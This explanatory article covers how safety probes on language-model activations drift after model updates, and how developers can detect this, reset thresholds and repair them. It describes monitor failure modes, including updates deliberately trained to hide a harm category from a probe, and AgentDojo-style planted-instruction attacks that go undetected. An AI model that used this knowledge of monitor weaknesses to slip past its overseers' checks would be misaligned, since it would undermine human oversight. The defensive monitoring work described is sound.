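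A model update changes a probe's scores even if the messages stay the same, because the new model produces different activations and the probe still applies its old weights. A new threshold is enough if all the scores move up or down together, but if their order changes, the developer has to repair the probe itself.

### Same ranking, more false alarms

Suppose a probe gives five benign messages the scores −4, −2, 0, 1 and 2, and three dangerous ones 1.5, 3 and 5. With a threshold of 2.5, it flags two of the dangerous messages and none of the benign ones. A model update then adds 1.5 to every score. The benign messages now score −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the same threshold flags two of them, along with all three dangerous messages. The order of the eight messages hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.93. Raising the threshold to 4 restores the original decisions.

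Such shifts multiply the false-positive rate most when the threshold is strict. If benign scores follow a bell curve, raising them all by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate from 5% to 26%, or about fivefold. At a stricter threshold, the same shift increases it from 0.1% to 1.8%, or 18-fold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far real updates move the false-positive rate. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later public version, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. They tested 16 updates to models with up to nine billion parameters, using two datasets for two of the updates and one for the rest, for a total of 18 test cases.

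The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the cases.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat version | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
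| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat version | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat version | × 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | × 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The factor for the first update is a little higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. Recall in the last two rows isn't comparable with recall in the first four because they use different datasets.

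Recall rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, so a developer who tested the updated system only on attacks would have concluded that it had improved. After the last update in the table, the probe missed almost two thirds of the harmful prompts, which a developer could not have detected from its AUROC of 0.973.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare kinds of training data. Fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than fine-tuning on general instructions. After only 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for the general data. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only once on each dataset, but the result suggests that safety updates may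 be more likely than other updates to require a new threshold.

The evidence is less clear on how often a developer should expect trouble. The 18 cases came in two groups of nine. In the first, mostly updates from a base model to its chat version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight cases. In the second, mostly updates from one chat model to the next or between stages of chat training, the rate changed by at least a factor of two in three cases. But only the second group used the usual chat formatting for prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. When thresholds were set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the rate changed by at least a factor of two in six of the 18 cases instead of eleven.

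### Checking and re-setting the threshold without labels

Most of the change comes down to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. In Shire and Kim's two-moment model, a benign prompt that scored *x* before the update scores

new score = *μ*₁ + (*x* − *μ*₀) × *σ*₁/*σ*₀

afterwards, where *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are those after it. Counting how many of these new scores reach the old threshold gives the modelled false-positive rate. For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any scores. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 tests across several layers. A model that included only the shift in the mean managed 73.0%. In the 22 tests where the rate had really moved, the figures were 77% and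 41%, so the spread of the scores matters as well as their average.

The same two numbers give a check that needs no labels beyond the benign prompts the developer used to set the threshold. The developer runs those prompts through the updated model and computes

estimated change = tail((*T* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁) / tail((*T* − *μ*₀)/*σ*₀)

where *T* is the threshold and tail(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the benign scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 0.65. That is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1.0%. After an update, the mean is −3 and the standard deviation 2.2. The threshold is now only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated rate is 4.9%. The check raises a warning if the rate has at least doubled or at least halved,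 so it would do so here.

Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold worked about as well, at 93.6% and 88.6%. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC caught 1.9%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6%, but it raised a warning in almost half of the cases where the rate had barely changed.

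If the rate has changed, the developer can recompute the threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. In all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A target of 0.1% would require many more prompts. The stored prompts must also come from a source that outsiders can't alter, because harmful prompts mixed in would push the new threshold too high.

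Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore recall. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the threshold was reset. On the other dataset, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. The AUROC barely reflected this loss, which was in the ranking among the highest scores. In the other seven cases, recall stayed close to its old level or rose.

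### When the ranking itself breaks

An earlier experiment had much worse results. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained logistic regressions to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models. Each embedding was the list of activations at the last token, scaled to a length of 1. They simulated model updates by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of updating the models. The AUROC fell from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, so changing the threshold would not help.

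The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and their confidence was above 80% in 72% of the errors. A developer monitoring average confidence on live traffic might have missed the failure.

The simulated change was much larger than the turn of about one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each coordinate separately, and the smaller embeddings have 896 coordinates. The noise therefore has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The noise was also different for each comment, which scrambles their order. A real update changes the network once, so similar messages tend to move in similar ways.

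Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they added the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector shifts every score of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking almost intact. They also caution that real updates may behave differently. Their experiment shows that a broken ranking can go unnoticed, but it is weak evidence that ordinary updates break rankings.

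Real updates sometimes damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful requests, personal information and two other targets, then changed the two language models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with small added modules did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones degraded least.

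These losses are larger than the ones Shire and Kim found, and neither study explains why. The choice of layer is probably part of the reason. Duan counted probes at six fixed layers, while the 18 cases above used the layer where each probe had worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw the AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

Even after a large drop in AUROC, the updated model's features usually still distinguished the two classes. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Only the final layer no longer matched the features, so refitting it was enough.

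Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map, one left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13. A developer who repairs the ranking this way should therefore set the threshold again afterwards.

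### Before a score may raise alarms

A threshold can also be wrong from the first day if the developer tested it on something other than what the system will do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists eight things to settle before testing. The examples in the table are for a monitor that watches an agent handling e-mail.

| To fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent carries out an instruction planted in an e-mail |
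| Available information | Everything the agent has read so far |
| Identity of a case | All attempts at one task stay in the same part of the data |
| Timing | Before the agent's next action |
| Unit | One whole task, however many steps it takes |
| Comparison | A text classifier that reads the same e-mails |
| Calibration | Separate benign tasks and a rule for choosing the threshold |
| Cost | Computation, reviewers' time and delays to harmless tasks |

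A false-positive rate measured per step understates the rate per task because false alarms add up. If each of *n* steps has a false-positive rate of *p* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps, and a rate of 0.1% becomes 4.9% over 50. A developer who wants to interrupt only 0.1% of harmless tasks has to set the threshold using the highest score in each task rather than the scores of single steps.

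Gao distinguishes three claims that need increasing amounts of evidence. Good ranking on new cases shows that the activations contain information about the target. To show that a probe adds something, the developer must also show that it beats a text classifier with access to the same information. To justify alarms, the developer must choose the threshold on separate data, then show on new cases that the threshold stays within the false-alarm budget and catches enough dangerous cases. None of the four monitoring tasks in the study met the last standard.

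On AgentDojo, a test environment where attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but raised them in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao calculated that a rate of at least 18.7% would have a 0.2% probability if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Each case combined ten attempts at a task, so these rates don't apply to an agent that tries once.

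Only 23 benign cases were available to calibrate the monitor for a web-browsing agent, and even a 10% false-positive budget requires 29. The monitor therefore raised no alarms. Gao reports this as a missing threshold rather than a false-positive rate of zero.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled traffic

A cost-based threshold also needs a current base rate, and most traffic has no labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a classifier that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then in 5% of them in January. If pneumonia looks the same as before, the increase shows how much more common it has become. With two classes, their method reduces to

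base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example of a million messages, the classifier flags 0.108% of traffic at the higher threshold. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.008%, and dividing by 79.9% gives the correct rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either greatly changes the estimate. If the true false-positive rate were 0.11%, the classifier would flag 1,180 messages a day, and the developer, still assuming 0.10%, would estimate a base rate more than twice the real one. If it were 0.09%, the estimate would be negative. Lipton and colleagues warn that their method can produce negative values for rare classes, which they replace with zero. An error of 0.01 percentage points is typical when a developer measures the false-positive rate on 100,000 benign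 messages. To estimate the base rate to within about 10%, the developer would need about 16 million benign messages.

An older method, from *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), estimates the new base rate from the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. It averages the probabilities over the new data and takes the result as the new base rate. It then uses Bayes' rule to correct the original probabilities for the change from the training base rate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If a classifier trained on an even mix gives three messages probabilities of 90%, 20% and 10%, the first average is 40%, the next is 36%, and the estimate settles at about 32%.

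In their experiment with artificial data, a neural network trained on an even mix of classes was tested on sets where 10% of cases belonged to one class. The repeated averaging estimated that share at 14.7%, and the method based on decisions estimated it at 18.1%. Both estimates were good enough to improve the classifier's accuracy, but rare harms leave far less room for error. Overestimating the average probability of harm in benign messages by just 0.01 percentage points is enough to double an estimate of one in 10,000.

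Both methods also assume that the inputs in each class and the way the classifier scores them have not changed. After the Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate to 15.12%, a developer who used the old error rates in the formula would conclude that 37% of traffic was harmful, even if none of it was. A developer should therefore rule out a model update or a change in benign traffic before treating a rise in flags as a rise in attacks.

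Reviewing a random sample of the flags works better for rare harms. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the day's 1,080 flags and find 22 dangerous messages. About 79 of the 1,080 flags would then be dangerous, and dividing by a recall of 80% gives about 99 dangerous messages a day, give or take 20. The estimate still depends on knowing the recall, which falls when attackers change their wording.

### A maintenance routine

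Before launch, the developer stores the benign messages that set the threshold and a separate set of dangerous messages that never enters training. The messages themselves must be kept, along with their scores, because a new model has to process them again. The dangerous set should cover every category of harm and stay secret. When Shire and Kim deliberately trained updates to hide one category from the probe, some updates passed both the AUROC rule and the check on benign scores, but testing on held-out harmful prompts revealed the loss of detection.

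The developer should test the threshold after every fine-tune or new version of the model, ideally before users get access. To do this, the developer runs the stored benign messages through the new model, measures what fraction score at or above the old threshold, and sets a new threshold if that fraction has changed. The developer then uses the dangerous messages to measure recall at the new threshold. Quantisation is less risky, but the test is quick enough to run then too. Changes to the chat format or system prompt also call for a test, since they change the activations.

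Between updates, the developer tracks the share of traffic that the classifier flags, and reviewers check some of the flagged messages each week. If the share rises but reviewers find no more dangerous messages than before, the benign traffic has probably changed, and the developer should draw a new random sample and use it to reset the threshold. Attacks that score below the threshold are never flagged, so a steady share doesn't prove that the threshold still works. Testers therefore need to keep writing new attacks, and the developer should add any that users report.

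The classifier needs retraining if recall stays low after the developer resets the threshold to the same false-positive rate. Suppose the old system caught 240 of 300 dangerous messages and the updated one catches 210. If 45 messages were caught only before the update and 15 only after, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the ranking has become worse. The developer should first refit the final layer on the new activations, which takes minutes and was enough in most of Duan's tests. If recall is still low on new messages, either the features don't separate these attacks from benign traffic well enough or the refit had too few examples of them. The developer then needs to collect more of the missed attacks, refit again, and retrain the features if that fails.
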